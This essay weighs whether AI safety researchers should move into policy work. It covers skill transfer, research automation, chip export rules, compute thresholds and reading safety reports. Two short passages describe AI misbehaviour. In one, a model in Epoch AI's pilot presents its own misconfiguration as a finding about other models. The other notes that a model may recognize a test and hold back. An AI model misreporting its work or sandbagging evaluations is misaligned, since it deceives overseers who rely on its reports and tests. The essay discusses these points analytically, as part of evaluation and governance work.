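A shortage of generalists is also a poor argument for keeping researchers out of generalist jobs. The stronger the evidence that those jobs would otherwise stay empty, the stronger the case for letting a mediocre candidate try.

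Scarcity doesn't show that researchers make bad generalists, either. Asya Bergal argues in *The case for AI safety capacity-building work* (2026) that many recent hires at research and policy organizations could found or help lead groups that bring people into the field, and would do more good there. Bergal makes grants to such groups at Coefficient Giving. Her examples include Marius Hobbhahn, who paused a machine-learning PhD and later founded Apollo Research, and Ryan Kidd, who trained as a physicist, sent the organizers of MATS a plan for improving the program and now co-leads it. She chose people whose work she admires, so the examples don't show how often such moves succeed. Hobbhahn and Kidd also both run organizations full of researchers, which is probably an easier move for a researcher than lobbying a parliament.

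Kairos and Constellation say they are not making a strong claim about whether generalists or researchers have more impact. But they think additional researchers now achieve less than earlier ones did, especially outside the top 10%, and that AI may automate safety research sooner than most other work. An average researcher therefore has more reason to move than an outstanding one.

Segerie reports that more and more technical people are joining advocacy organizations and that they often do very well, especially alongside colleagues who know how institutions work. A researcher on such a team doesn't have to lobby better than its lobbyists. A former employee of Green-Lowe's center gave mixed reasons for its closure, including funders' preference for research and the center's own mistakes. The most significant mistake was probably hiring too fast, which left gaps in skills such as technical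 expertise, which a researcher might have supplied.

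## The case for staying in research

An exceptional alignment researcher may have good reason to stay even if the average one should leave. The argument is that a few people produce most of the useful results, so their work can remain valuable after a typical researcher's work no longer is.

In the earlier example, someone who can do 10 units of research or 6 of policy work in a year should take an open policy job when *v*, the value of a unit of research, is below 0.6. Someone who is three times as good at research, but no better at policy, should take it only when

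30*v* < 6, which means *v* < 0.2.

If alignment turns out easier than people feared and *v* drops from 1 to 0.5, the ordinary researcher should leave and the exceptional one should stay. But this assumes the exceptional researcher is no better than the ordinary one at policy. Someone three times as good at both has the same break-even value of *v* as the ordinary researcher, 0.6, and should leave too. So the argument for staying applies only to people whose talent is specific to research, and a strong publication record could also come from being quick at everything.

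### Trying research first

A related argument, aimed at people choosing a first career, circulated on the Effective Altruism Forum in the early 2020s. People can't tell how good they would be at something until they try it. Careers also differ enormously in how much good they do, so a newcomer should start with the one that would matter most if it went well, and rule it out only on good evidence. Technical safety research ranked first under this argument, because policy and community-building would help only if researchers eventually solved the technical problem. If research is more than ten times as valuable as policy, adding 0.01% to the world's research does more good than adding 0.1% to its policy work. The trial was supposed to take a few months at most, and anyone who found it miserable could quit.

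The argument depends on research being the bottleneck for all other work. If ordinary training produces models that do what developers intend, policy work no longer has to wait for a technical breakthrough, and research is no longer the top priority. The argument also used an earlier count of 100 to 200 people doing this research full-time, while Kairos and Constellation now put the field at a few thousand researchers.

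The person who made the argument withdrew its conclusion in May 2023, because governance had come to look more tractable and alignment research less so. In the revised version, they advised most people starting out to try to contribute to governance. They made an exception for people with outlier research talent or a very strong fit for something else, and that exception is more or less the case for staying in research.

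The reasoning about trials also works differently for someone who has already spent five years in alignment, because they know how good they are at research but not how good they would be at policy. If the aim is to test high-stakes options without a large commitment, they should probably spend a few months on a policy project.

### What people lose when they change occupation

Labor economists have measured how much skill people take with them to a new occupation. Older studies mostly divided skills into general ones, which are useful anywhere, and specific ones, which workers lose when they leave. In a draft of *How General is Human Capital?*, Gathmann and Schönberg (2008) proposed an intermediate category called task-specific human capital. This is skill at particular tasks, such as negotiating or analyzing data, and it keeps its value in any occupation that uses a similar mix of tasks.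 A carpenter who becomes a cabinet maker keeps more of it than one who becomes a baker.

To measure how similar occupations are, they used German surveys that asked 30,000 employees at a time which of 19 tasks they performed. For each of 64 occupations this gives the share of workers who do each task. If *a* and *b* are those shares in two occupations, the distance between the occupations is

1 − Σ*ab* / √(Σ*a*² × Σ*b*²),

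where the sums run over all the tasks. The distance is 0 if the two occupations use the same mix of tasks and 1 if they have none in common. The average is 0.24, and the longest move in the data is between banker and unskilled construction worker. Gathmann and Schönberg then followed the jobs and wages of more than 100,000 workers through social security records from 1975 to 2001.

Their estimates for university graduates come from men who lost their jobs when a plant closed, and so hadn't chosen to leave. Each year in an occupation added about 1% to wages through skills useful only there, and about 2.3% through task-specific skills. After ten years, then,

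wage loss ≈ 10 × (1% + 2.3% × *d*),

where *d* is the share of task-specific skill that doesn't carry over. For a short move, closer than nine in ten of those people actually make, the loss is 12.3%. For a move longer than nine in ten, it is 30.1%. Over the first ten years of a graduate's career, task-specific skills account for about 40% of the wage growth that comes from accumulating skill. The published article, *How general is human capital?* (2010), puts their contribution at up to 52% of overall wage growth.

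The survey included no alignment researchers, so the task shares below are invented to show how the measure would treat two possible moves.

| Share of workers who do the task | Alignment researcher | Evaluator | Legislative aide |
|---|---|---|---|
| Programming | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.1 |
| Designing experiments | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.1 |
| Writing | 0.7 | 0.8 | 0.9 |
| Negotiating | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.9 |

The distance from alignment research is about 0.01 for evaluation and 0.47 for legislative work. A researcher with ten years' experience would lose about 10% of their productivity by moving to evaluation and a little over 20% by becoming a legislative aide. Nearly all of the loss in evaluation would come from losing the use of know-how specific to the old job. For a researcher with three years' experience, the losses would be only about 3% and 6%.

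I expect most people would guess higher, and the figures are, if anything, too low. They leave out the loss of a job that suited the worker unusually well, which is what an exceptional researcher gives up. They also describe West German men in the last quarter of the twentieth century and exclude civil servants, which many researchers who moved into policy would become. Still, a loss of a fifth is small next to the disagreement about *v*, since two well-informed people's estimates can easily differ by a factor of ten. So lost skill isn't a strong argument for staying, except perhaps for veterans considering a long move.

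The wage figures also compare workers' pay with what the same workers earned before, so they don't show whether a researcher who has kept 80% of their productivity would do better as a legislative aide than a generalist who has done the job for years.

### Pay and the way back

A researcher who leaves an AI company for a ministry will probably take a pay cut far larger than 20%. Governments and nonprofits pay less than AI companies for the same work, as 80,000 Hours warns, so the cut is a poor measure of lost skill. A researcher who leaves a university may lose little or no pay.

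The pay cut mainly affects the researcher and their family, and it affects others only by reducing what the researcher donates. Suppose someone earning $400,000 donates a fifth of it, then moves to a job that pays $150,000 and still donates a fifth. Their donations fall from $80,000 to $30,000 a year, and the lost $50,000 might have paid a good part of a generalist's salary. For someone who donates very little, the pay cut hardly changes how much good they do, although it may well determine whether they stay in the job.

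The difficulty of returning to research is less clear. Gathmann and Schönberg's measure gives workers who return to an occupation full credit for their past years in it. This is accurate only if they forget nothing and the occupation stays the same, and machine learning does not stay the same. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* describes a benchmark that tests whether AI systems can reproduce research results. They succeeded about 20% of the time in 2024 and saturated the benchmark fifteen months later. Someone who left research in 2024 and came back two years later would find AI systems doing most of the field's apprentice work.

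Researchers who leave may also stop wanting to return. One technical researcher left in 2024 to co-direct a university AI safety group, planning to go back after about a year, but stayed because they enjoyed running organizations more than research. That was a good outcome for them, but it shows that a policy job intended as a short detour could become permanent.

Spending a year retraining also means losing a year of useful work. Suppose there is a chance *h* each year that later work stops mattering because AI has by then settled things one way or the other. A person with steady output can then expect 1/*h* more useful years, so a year's delay loses them a share *h* of everything they would have achieved, which is 5% if the annual chance is 5% and 20% if it is 20%. One reader of the forum argument built a more detailed model, with a 5% annual chance and rapidly growing productivity, in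 which the loss was 6.6%. Retraining for a year would then be worthwhile if it made the person about 7% more useful afterward, which is a modest gain.

### When AI does the research

All of this treats a researcher's output as fixed, but AI is changing it quickly. According to Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* (September 2026), its model Claude led 26% of the company's AI research and development work in August, under human supervision, up from less than 1% in February. The estimate uses ratings that Anthropic's own models gave the work.

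In an 11-week outside investigation summarized in Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026), METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks at about twice its earlier pace, and tentatively attributed about 80% of the speed-up to AI. The estimates ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 times the earlier pace, depending on how METR analyzed the benchmarks. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence the evaluators had found most informative, according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026).

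Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, gave models some of its own staff's work and graded the results as it would an employee's. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reports that the best two models met 65% of the requirements in October. The models did better at coding and data analysis than at work that needed judgment. In one pilot experiment, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra set the text limit too low for the models it was testing, so 22% of the runs returned no answer. It then presented those failures as a key finding about the models. A month later, *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reported that none of six newer models met the employee standard on any task, although the best, Claude Fable 5.2, met 82% of the requirements. On research tasks, the models reused existing ideas and settled for their first attempts.

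People draw opposite conclusions from this. Some think research labor will lose its value sooner than policy labor, because a model can run an experiment but can't sit on a committee. Others think a person who knows which experiments to run can now get far more done. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) gives the second view some direct support. In about 400,000 sessions with Anthropic's coding agent, people made most of the decisions about what to do, and Claude made most of the decisions about how to do it. The more a person knew about the subject, the more work Claude did per instruction. But these were mostly not research sessions, and a lawyer's expertise in law would count as much as a researcher's in machine learning.

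Both conclusions may be right at different times. Suppose AI does a share *s* of the work in each research project, the researcher does the rest, and AI doesn't speed up policy work. The researcher can then complete 1/(1 − *s*) times as many projects in the same time.

| Share of the work AI does | Research per year | Move, with open jobs, if *v* is below |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 10 | 0.60 |
| 26% | 13.5 | 0.44 |
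| 50% | 20 | 0.30 |
| 90% | 100 | 0.06 |
| 100% | nothing that depends on the researcher | always |

The value lost when a researcher leaves rises steeply with automation as long as the research still needs them for something, and falls to zero when it doesn't. The table holds *v*, the value of each result, constant, which favors research. An additional result is presumably worth less once there are ten times as many, and if *v* falls as fast as output rises, automation doesn't change the loss until the last row. If AI speeds up policy work as much as research, the threshold also stays the same.

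How close the last row is depends on judgment, which Epoch found lacking but which is improving. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* describes an internal experiment on choosing the next step at difficult points in real research sessions. Claude matched the human researcher's judgment 51% of the time in November 2025 and 64% in April 2026. I don't think a researcher should count on being needed for even five years. For now, the researchers with the most reason to stay are those who choose the questions and would notice that an experiment's budget was too small. Those who mainly carry out other people's well-specified experiments are already competing with the models.

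Anyone who expects full automation soon also has to think about when to start learning another job. In the earlier five-year example, a researcher who moved into political work produced 14 units in all, but only 6 in the first three years. Suppose that AI makes human researchers redundant after two years. Staying until then yields 20 units of research followed by three years of political work at a beginner's pace, or 20*v* + 6. Moving now is better when

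14 > 20*v* + 6, which means *v* < 0.4.

Without automation, the threshold was 0.28. Researchers who may be replaced therefore have a reason to leave before that happens, provided political work still matters in the later years.

### One more senior post at a lab

People who argue for staying in research often assume that this means working at a leading AI company. Geoffrey Irving, chief scientist of the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), the government body that tests advanced models, argues that a unique senior post in government or a nonprofit matters more than another senior post at such a company.

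Irving holds a post of this kind, but the argument doesn't depend on that. The earlier calculations assumed that when a researcher leaves, most of their research is lost. At a company with a long queue of strong applicants, someone else will take the job. If the replacement would produce 9 units of research instead of 10, leaving costs only 1 unit. If the researcher would also produce 6 units in the government post where the next candidate would produce 4, and neither runner-up would otherwise have done anything useful, the researcher should move when

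2 > *v*.

That holds even if a unit of research is worth considerably more than a unit of policy work. If an exceptional researcher produces 30 units and their replacement would produce 10, the move loses 20 units of research, and the condition becomes 2 > 20*v, or *v* < 0.1. So Irving's reply is strongest for good senior researchers whom a lab could replace, and weaker for the few it couldn't, unless the government would find it even harder to get somebody else. A chief scientist in government still chooses research questions and judges results, so someone who takes such a post may give up little research.

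## Which governance problems turn on machine-learning knowledge

How much a researcher adds to AI governance depends on the problem. One way to sort the problems is by whether a policy would fail if the people working on it got the law, the politics and the money right but believed something false about machine learning. A minister who thinks programmers write a chatbot's answers in advance can still set up and fund a good AI regulator, but a regulator who assumes a model can't do something because it failed to do it in a test may approve a dangerous model.

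Officials may not need a researcher to avoid such a mistake, even when it would ruin a policy. A briefing is enough if they can learn the relevant fact in an afternoon and apply it themselves. They need to hire a specialist if the policy depends on a calculation or design that they can use but couldn't produce. They need a researcher in charge when the decision is itself a technical judgment, because an official who couldn't do the work also couldn't tell a good answer from a bad one.

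In the earlier example with a single policy job, the case for moving was stronger the more the researcher would outperform the generalist. Most of that advantage disappears when a briefing can give the generalist the machine-learning knowledge the job requires.

### Thirty-eight technical problems

Reuel, Bucknall and colleagues (2024), in *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance*, compiled a catalog of technical problems whose solutions would help people govern AI, and revised it in 2025. They sort the problems by what a regulator, auditor or developer needs to be able to do:

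- assess AI systems and their effects;
- get access to the systems and to the resources for studying them;
- verify what developers claim about them;
- secure them against theft and misuse;
- turn broad goals into concrete requirements;
- monitor the industry as a whole.

Assessment, access, verification and security each apply to data, computing power, models, and the use of models. Verifying computing power, for example, includes finding out where a chip is and what its owner is running on it. Securing models in use includes building models that nobody can retrain for harmful purposes.

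The catalog includes a guide that matches its 38 problem areas to readers' backgrounds. The guide recommends 29 areas to people who know machine learning, but only nine of those exclusively to them. These nine include reliable evaluation, tracing a model's behavior to its training data, making a model forget something it has learned, and building models that resist modification. The guide also recommends the other 20 to people from fields such as cryptography, hardware engineering or cybersecurity. It lists preventing model theft, for example, under four kinds of specialist. The remaining nine of the 38 areas aren't listed under machine learning. Some of them, such as tamper-proof hardware, belong to other fields, but they also include the evaluation of AI agents, which clearly requires knowledge of machine learning.

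The guide shows where people with a given background could contribute, but it doesn't show that a policy would fail without them. Reuel, Bucknall and colleagues write that solving every problem in the catalog would not solve AI governance, and that many governance problems may depend mostly on non-technical solutions, such as giving the countries that AI affects a say in international decisions.

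### Chip export controls

In October 2022 the Bureau of Industry and Security, which administers export controls within the US Commerce Department, restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China. A chip needed a license if its processing performance reached 4,800 and it could also exchange data with other chips at 600 gigabytes per second. Processing performance is the number of operations a chip can do per second, in trillions, multiplied by the number of bits in each operation.

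Nvidia's A100 met both thresholds. Within months, Nvidia offered Chinese customers the A800, which had the same processing performance but a link speed of only 400 gigabytes per second. Reuel, Bucknall and colleagues quote an assessment that the A800 could still do complex AI tasks and was a top seller in China until the rule changed.

The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) dropped the test's condition on link speed, so a processing performance of 4,800 was enough to require a license. Some weaker chips also needed one if they had enough performance per square millimeter, which made it harder to sell several small chips in place of one large one.

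| Nvidia chip | Processing performance | Link speed (gigabytes per second) | Memory bandwidth (terabytes per second) | Above the 2022 lines? | Above the 2023 lines? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A100 | 4,992 | 600 | about 2 | Yes | Yes |
| A800 | 4,992 | 400 | about 2 | No | Yes |
| H20 | 2,368 | 900 | about 4 | No | No |

Predicting the A800 would have taken little knowledge of hardware or machine learning. If a rule covers only chips that exceed both of two limits, a seller needs to get under just one, and any tax lawyer would expect the seller to pick the cheaper option. Judging how much the A800's slower chip-to-chip link would matter was harder. Engineers train a large model on thousands of chips that constantly exchange results, so a slower link wastes time. How much it wastes depends on how they divide the work. DeepSeek trained the model that surprised Washington on H800s, a later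 Nvidia chip with the same reduced link speed, and wrote its own software to ease the bottleneck.

So the knowledge missing in 2022 was partly about hardware and partly about how engineers train large models. The catalog lists the choice of chip specifications under both hardware engineering and machine-learning theory. The bureau could get this knowledge without putting a researcher in charge. It consulted its technical advisory committees, which bring in industry expertise, before the 2022 rule, though it says national security required it to act fast. It then worked with them extensively on the 2023 figures and considered 43 public comments. Since chip companies have a stake in the rules, the bureau presumably also needs a few specialists of its own to check what industry tells it.

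The gap in the 2023 rule had more to do with machine learning. Nvidia's next chip for China, the H20, had about half the A800's processing performance but twice its memory bandwidth, the speed at which a chip reads from its memory. Training depends mainly on processing performance. But when a model generates an answer, the chip has to read the model's parameters (the numbers that training adjusts) from memory again for each new token (a word or part of one), so memory bandwidth often limits the speed. The H20 was therefore weak for training but good for running models.

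This mattered much more after late 2024, when companies began releasing models that reason at length before they answer. The US began requiring a license for the H20 in April 2025. In January 2026 the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* opened the way for some sales of a stronger chip, the H200, and its limits covered memory bandwidth as well as processing performance, according to the Compute Law Blog. A hardware engineer could have described the H20 accurately in 2023, but predicting that running models would soon matter so much required a judgment about where the research was heading, which a machine-learning researcher could easily have got wrong too.

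### Renting chips instead of buying them

Chinese companies could also rent restricted chips in other countries' data centers. In January 2026 the US House of Representatives voted 369 to 22 to close this loophole, with a bill that Introl's *BIS Export Policy Shift* identifies as the Remote Access Security Act. 80,000 Hours calls this the easy part. Somebody still had to decide how much rented computing power was too much, how to add up rentals from different places, and how data center operators would know what their customers were doing.

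Under an export rule that took effect on November 19, an exporter needs a license if it knows that its chips will go to a data center that provides "significant" computing power to companies with their headquarters or ultimate parent in China, Macau or another country under a US arms embargo. According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), "significant" means a total processing performance above 12,000,000, added up over all the chips. Data centers networked to work as one are counted together. Data centers already above that threshold have 90 days to get a license.

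Some arithmetic shows what the line means in practice. For 16-bit operations, 12,000,000 corresponds to

12,000,000 ÷ 16 = 750,000 trillion, or 7.5 × 10¹⁷ operations per second.

Training runs rarely keep chips fully busy. At 40% of full speed the customer gets 3 × 10¹⁷ useful operations per second, so training a model at the EU's threshold of 10²⁵ operations would take

10²⁵ ÷ (3 × 10¹⁷) ≈ 3.3 × 10⁷ seconds, or a little over a year.

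It would take about half as long with 8-bit numbers, because recent chips process them twice as fast. A specialist can do this calculation in minutes, and an official can use the result without redoing it.

Deciding how to treat separate sites is harder. A customer might rent just under the limit from several unconnected data centers and try to train one model across all of them. The loophole is small if this is very inefficient, but if someone finds an efficient method, the limit and the definition of linked data centers may need to change. Reuel, Bucknall and colleagues list the efficiency of such decentralized training as an open problem, so here an agency does need someone who follows the research. Working out who ultimately owns the customer, though, is a job for lawyers and investigators.

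A researcher who wanted to influence the 12,000,000 figure would also have had to reach the Treasury and the National Security Council. Those two bodies wrote and directed the rule, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026).

### Thresholds for training compute

The EU's 10²⁵ threshold looks forbidding, but officials can learn to estimate which side of it a model falls on. When a model processes a token, it multiplies each parameter by some number and adds the result to a running total, which makes two operations per parameter. To learn from the token, it has to work out how each intermediate result contributed to the error, and then how each parameter did. Each of these steps takes about two more operations per parameter. That makes six in all, so

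training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens.

For a model with 400 billion parameters and 15 trillion tokens of training text, this gives

6 × (4 × 10¹¹) × (1.5 × 10¹³) = 3.6 × 10²⁵ operations.

The model is well above the EU's threshold but well below 10²⁶, the level at which President Biden's now-revoked executive order required developers to report.

One way to misapply the formula is to count all of a model's parameters. Many recent models use only some of them for each token, and only those count. DeepSeek's V3 has 671 billion parameters but uses 37 billion at a time, and its developers trained it on 14.8 trillion tokens. The correct estimate is about 3.3 × 10²⁴ operations, which is below the EU's threshold. An official who used all 671 billion would get 6 × 10²⁵ and wrongly conclude that the model was far above the threshold, an error that one more sentence in the briefing could prevent.

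Training compute excludes the computing power a model uses after training, and a briefing can't fix that. *Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) reviewed the EU, US and UK approaches and found that none attaches any obligation to that use. Running a model takes about two operations per parameter for each token, so a 1,000-token answer from the 400-billion-parameter model takes 8 × 10¹⁴ operations. If the model makes 100 attempts of 10,000 tokens each and picks the best, it uses a thousand times as many operations and may solve a much harder problem, but its training compute is still 3.6 × 10²⁵ operations.

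Some evidence suggests that this matters in practice. In *Comprehensive AI governance requires addressing non-model capability gains*, Goemans, Altman and colleagues (2026) report that a method for combining many attempts let a model with only 4 billion parameters perform about as well as larger reasoning models such as OpenAI's o3-mini. They also cite research showing that specialized data improved a model as much as a thousandfold increase in training compute would have. Most of the team works at Google DeepMind, which might prefer rules that also apply to the companies using its models, but the paper's examples are easy enough to check.

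Distillation, which means training a model on a stronger model's outputs, gets around the threshold in another way. Suppose a developer trains a model with 8 billion parameters on 1 trillion tokens written by the 400-billion-parameter model. The training takes

6 × (8 × 10⁹) × 10¹² = 4.8 × 10²² operations,

which is about 200 times below the EU's line. A customer just under the November rule's limit on rented chips could do it in about two days. The preamble to the EU's AI Act says that computing power used to generate training data should count too. That adds 2 × (4 × 10¹¹) × 10¹² = 8 × 10²³ operations, and the total is still only about a twelfth of the threshold. The much larger sum that went into training the stronger model doesn't count toward the smaller one, although the smaller one benefits from it.

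Even with these gaps, Ansari thinks the threshold works as a first screen for choosing which models regulators should look at. The European Commission can also designate a model below the threshold as a systemic risk, but somebody first has to notice that the model is dangerous. That takes a researcher's judgment, and so does deciding when the threshold has become such a poor measure of actual danger that regulators should replace it.

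Other specialists would do much of the work on a replacement. Ansari rated 20 ways of governing models in use and found that 15 rely on technology that companies already sell or run. But none of them would work against a capable state that runs the model itself, and fine-tuning removes the controls built into a model. The ratings are largely one person's opinion. A second rater checked seven of them and agreed on five. If the ratings are about right, the obstacles have at least as much to do with security and enforcement as with machine learning.

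### Reading a safety report

Before releasing a model, AI companies test whether it could help someone do serious harm, such as by breaking into a power company's network. If an AI company reports that its model failed all 50 attempts at this, a regulator has to decide what that result shows.

Part of the answer is ordinary statistics. A model that succeeds 1% of the time would fail all 50 attempts with probability

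0.99⁵⁰ ≈ 0.61,

so the result is quite compatible with a 1% success rate. An attacker who tried 300 times would then succeed at least once with probability

1 − 0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 0.95.

At the usual 95% level of confidence, 50 failures rule out only success rates above about 6%. Any competent statistician could point this out.

But the statistics apply only to attempts made in the same way. The model may have failed because it refused to help, and an attacker who got around the refusal might do better. It may have reached its text limit before it finished, as happened in Epoch AI's pilot experiment. The testers may have phrased the task badly, or the model may have recognized the test and held back. A failed test therefore doesn't show that the model can't do the task. Reuel, Bucknall and colleagues conclude that tests of behavior give only a lower bound on how much harm a model could do.

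Outsiders can also improve a model after its release. Google DeepMind connected a language model to a code browser and a debugger, and the resulting system, Big Sleep, became the first agent of its kind to find a previously unknown security flaw. Goemans and colleagues point out that good combinations like this spread freely once someone works them out. The developer can't anticipate them all. Governments may also add classified data that no outside tester has seen. Goemans and colleagues describe developers moving from asking what a model can do to asking what a person with given resources and time could get it to do.

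If skilled testers spent a month trying to draw a dangerous capability out of a model, gave it good tools, removed its tendency to refuse and still failed, that is good evidence that an amateur with a weekend to spare would fail too. It is much weaker evidence that a foreign intelligence service would fail. So the regulator has to judge how hard the testers tried compared with the attackers it worries about, and the testers' report may not give enough detail to do that.

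A briefing would prompt an official to ask about these things, but the official couldn't judge the company's answers. A hired specialist could, but only if the agency let them demand another test and delay a decision. This is the clearest case for putting a researcher in charge. It also suits alignment researchers more than other machine-learning specialists. One way to check a test is to run it on a model organism built to have the dangerous property, which alignment researchers know how to make. This method won't work for dangers that appear only in the most capable models. Reuel, Bucknall and colleagues also describe interpretability, another alignment specialty, as a much-discussed but largely untested way to go beyond tests of behavior.

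### Votes, budgets and treaties

Many other problems in AI governance can be solved even by people who are wrong about machine learning. The 369 representatives who voted to close the chip-rental loophole didn't need to know how training a model differs from running one, and some of them probably didn't know. The coalition depended on members agreeing that Chinese companies shouldn't get around the export rules, and on party leaders putting the bill to a vote.

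In the same month, the Bureau of Industry and Security switched from a presumption of denial to case-by-case review for licenses to sell H200s to China. The conditions include a 25% tariff and a 50% cap on volume, according to Introl. A researcher could estimate how much H200s would speed up a Chinese lab. Whether the revenue and diplomatic benefits justify that speedup is a political choice, on which the researcher has no special authority.

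Better legal drafting, rather than better knowledge of chips or models, would have prevented some of the confusion about the chip rules. In 2025 the bureau announced that it would not enforce a rule from the end of the Biden administration. In May 2026 it had to clarify that an older requirement still applied to Chinese-owned companies outside China, as Greenberg Traurig's *Enforcement Pause Has Limits* explains.

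Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues (2026), in *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance*, found that regulators and independent groups define, classify, monitor and report AI incidents inconsistently, which makes the data hard to analyze. They propose common principles and a reporting template. An alignment researcher could advise on which details of a model's behavior to record, but getting dozens of institutions to use the same template is mostly a matter of negotiation and law.

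Liability law mainly needs lawyers. Suppose one company trains a model, another fine-tunes it, and a hospital's use of it harms a patient. Legislators have to decide who owes a duty to the patient and who can best afford insurance. Technical evidence matters when the parties dispute what caused the harm, and courts already hire expert witnesses for that. Establishing the cause could become harder if many AI agents act together. Reuel, Bucknall and colleagues consider tracing an outcome to one of those agents an open problem. A rule that made the responsible agent's owner pay would be useless if nobody could identify the agent.

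Treaties mix the two kinds of problem more thoroughly. Bargaining depends on what each government wants, what it will give up, and whether it believes the other side. But a limit on training runs would fail if inspectors couldn't tell training from other uses of the same chips. Nobody yet has a way to do this that protects customers' privacy and stays reliable when a customer disguises the work. Negotiators can leave that problem to specialists, as long as they consult the specialists before promising anything.

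An agency's budget depends on appropriations committees, and its staffing depends on pay scales and hiring rules. A technical researcher has no advantage in raising a salary cap, but would be useful in interviews, where someone has to distinguish good evaluators from candidates who only talk fluently about the work. A few days of an outside expert's time may be enough for that.

In its *Request for proposals*, Open Philanthropy divided the AI governance work it wanted to fund into six areas: technical governance, government policy, company policy, international governance, law, and strategy. Only the first is technical by definition, although company policy includes model evaluations and strategy includes forecasting AI progress. The list is only a rough guide to the balance between technical and other work, because it doesn't show how much money or how many jobs there are in each area.

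Several of these problems involve both technical and political decisions, which the table separates where possible. The last column gives the minimum expertise a capable generalist's office would probably need to handle each problem.

| Problem | Knowledge that matters most | What is enough |
|---|---|---|
| Winning a vote | Legislators' interests, coalitions, procedure | A briefing |
| Securing a budget | Appropriations and agency politics | A briefing |
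| Staffing an agency | Pay and hiring rules | A briefing, with a specialist for technical interviews |
| Writing liability law | Tort law and insurance | A briefing, with expert witnesses in disputed cases |
| Setting up incident reports | Standards, law, negotiation | A briefing |
| Bargaining over a treaty | Diplomacy and the other side's aims | A briefing |
| Verifying a treaty on training runs | Hardware, cryptography, machine learning | Hired specialists, with researchers to develop the methods |
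| Estimating a model's training compute | The formula and which parameters count | A briefing |
| Choosing chip specifications for export rules | Chip design, and how training and running a model use a chip | A hired specialist |
| Limiting rented computing power | Networks, company ownership, decentralized training | Hired specialists |
| Preventing theft of a model | Cybersecurity, hardware and software engineering | A hired specialist |
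| Deciding whether a compute threshold still tracks danger | Machine learning and the direction of research | A researcher in charge |
| Judging a failed dangerous-capability test | Experimental machine learning, and how attackers could get more from the model | A researcher in charge |
| Checking whether a test would detect a hidden property | Alignment research, especially model organisms and interpretability | A researcher in charge |

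## What scientists do when they advise policymakers on AI

How much a researcher adds depends on the kind of advice the job involves. Telling a regulator how much computing power a model took depends mostly on machine-learning knowledge, while urging a governor to sign a bill may require very little of it.

### Four ways to advise

The political scientist Roger Pielke described four roles for scientists in his 2007 book *The Honest Broker*, and later summarized them in *Making sense of science in policy and politics*. A *pure scientist* does research and stays out of policy. A *science arbiter* answers factual questions that a decision-maker asks. An *issue advocate* tries to narrow the choice, often to a single option. An *honest broker of policy alternatives* sets out the options, and sometimes adds new ones, so that the decision-maker can choose. Pielke compares the broker to a travel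 website, which lists possible destinations and leaves the choice to the traveler.

The right role for a scientist depends on how much people agree about values and how certain the facts are. In the book's chapter *Values* (2007), Pielke imagines a group facing two decisions. If a tornado is coming, everyone wants to survive, and the group needs to know where the tornado is and how fast it is moving. If the group has to decide whether to allow abortion in its community, measurements won't bring the two sides together.

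| Role | When it suits | An AI example |
|---|---|---|
| Pure scientist | No decision depends on the research | Publishing a paper on how networks store facts |
| Science arbiter | People agree on the aim, and research can answer the question | Telling a regulator whether a model's training passed 10²⁵ operations |
| Issue advocate | People dispute the aim or the facts, and the scientist wants one option to win | Urging a governor to sign a bill |
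| Honest broker | People dispute the aim or the facts, and the decision-maker needs to see the options | Comparing licensing, liability and disclosure rules |

Pielke accepts advocacy as a normal part of democracy but objects to stealth advocacy, in which scientists present a political preference as if it followed from the science. An alignment researcher who tells a committee that the evidence requires a licensing agency is doing this, because evidence can show that a model is dangerous but not how much a country should give up to control it.

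He also thinks committees make better arbiters and brokers than individuals do, because nobody knows everything relevant to a policy. A committee seat may take only a few weeks a year, so a researcher could serve without changing jobs. In the earlier example, a researcher produces 10 units of research a year, so two weeks on a committee would take away 0.4 units, assuming 50 working weeks. If a unit of policy work is worth as much as a unit of research, the seat is worth taking when it yields more than 0.4 units of policy work, a tenth of what the generalist produces in a full year. Many researchers could probably produce that much.

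The main criticism of the scheme, made in a 2008 American Scientist review of the book, is that the line between disputes about facts and disputes about values moves as people learn more. Burning a lot of fuel looked like a private choice until climate scientists understood its effects. The review adds that experts sometimes do more good by narrowing the options. In Britain, a 1984 report on embryo research set a limit of 14 days of development, which both scientists and the public could accept. A limit on how much help an AI model may give with making a pathogen would similarly have to depend on both what testers can measure and what people will accept.

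*From Honest Brokers to Thoughtful Partisans?* (Dotson, 2022) suggests another role, the thoughtful partisan, who openly takes a side but looks for steps that opponents can also accept. Massachusetts, for example, charges firms for using toxic chemicals, and a state institute helps them find affordable substitutes, which turned some opponents into supporters. An alignment researcher could do something similar without leaving research, by making a safeguard so cheap that companies stop fighting the rule that requires it.

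### Doing the research and being able to discuss it

Pielke's roles don't specify how much an adviser needs to know. *The Third Wave of Science Studies* (Collins and Evans, 2002) distinguishes contributory expertise, which is enough to add to a field, from interactional expertise, which is enough to discuss the field seriously with those who contribute to it.

Collins acquired the second kind by spending years among physicists trying to detect gravitational waves. *Expertise Revisited I* (Collins and Evans, 2015) reproduces part of an argument Collins had in 2000 with the project's director, Barry Barish. Barish said a 40-meter prototype had already reached the low noise level that the new 4-kilometer detectors needed, so the rest was engineering. Collins asked whether the large detectors would run in the same configuration. They would not, and Barish conceded that this could bring new noise,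 though he considered it a routine problem. Collins later passed as a gravitational-wave physicist in a test where judges compared written answers to non-mathematical questions.

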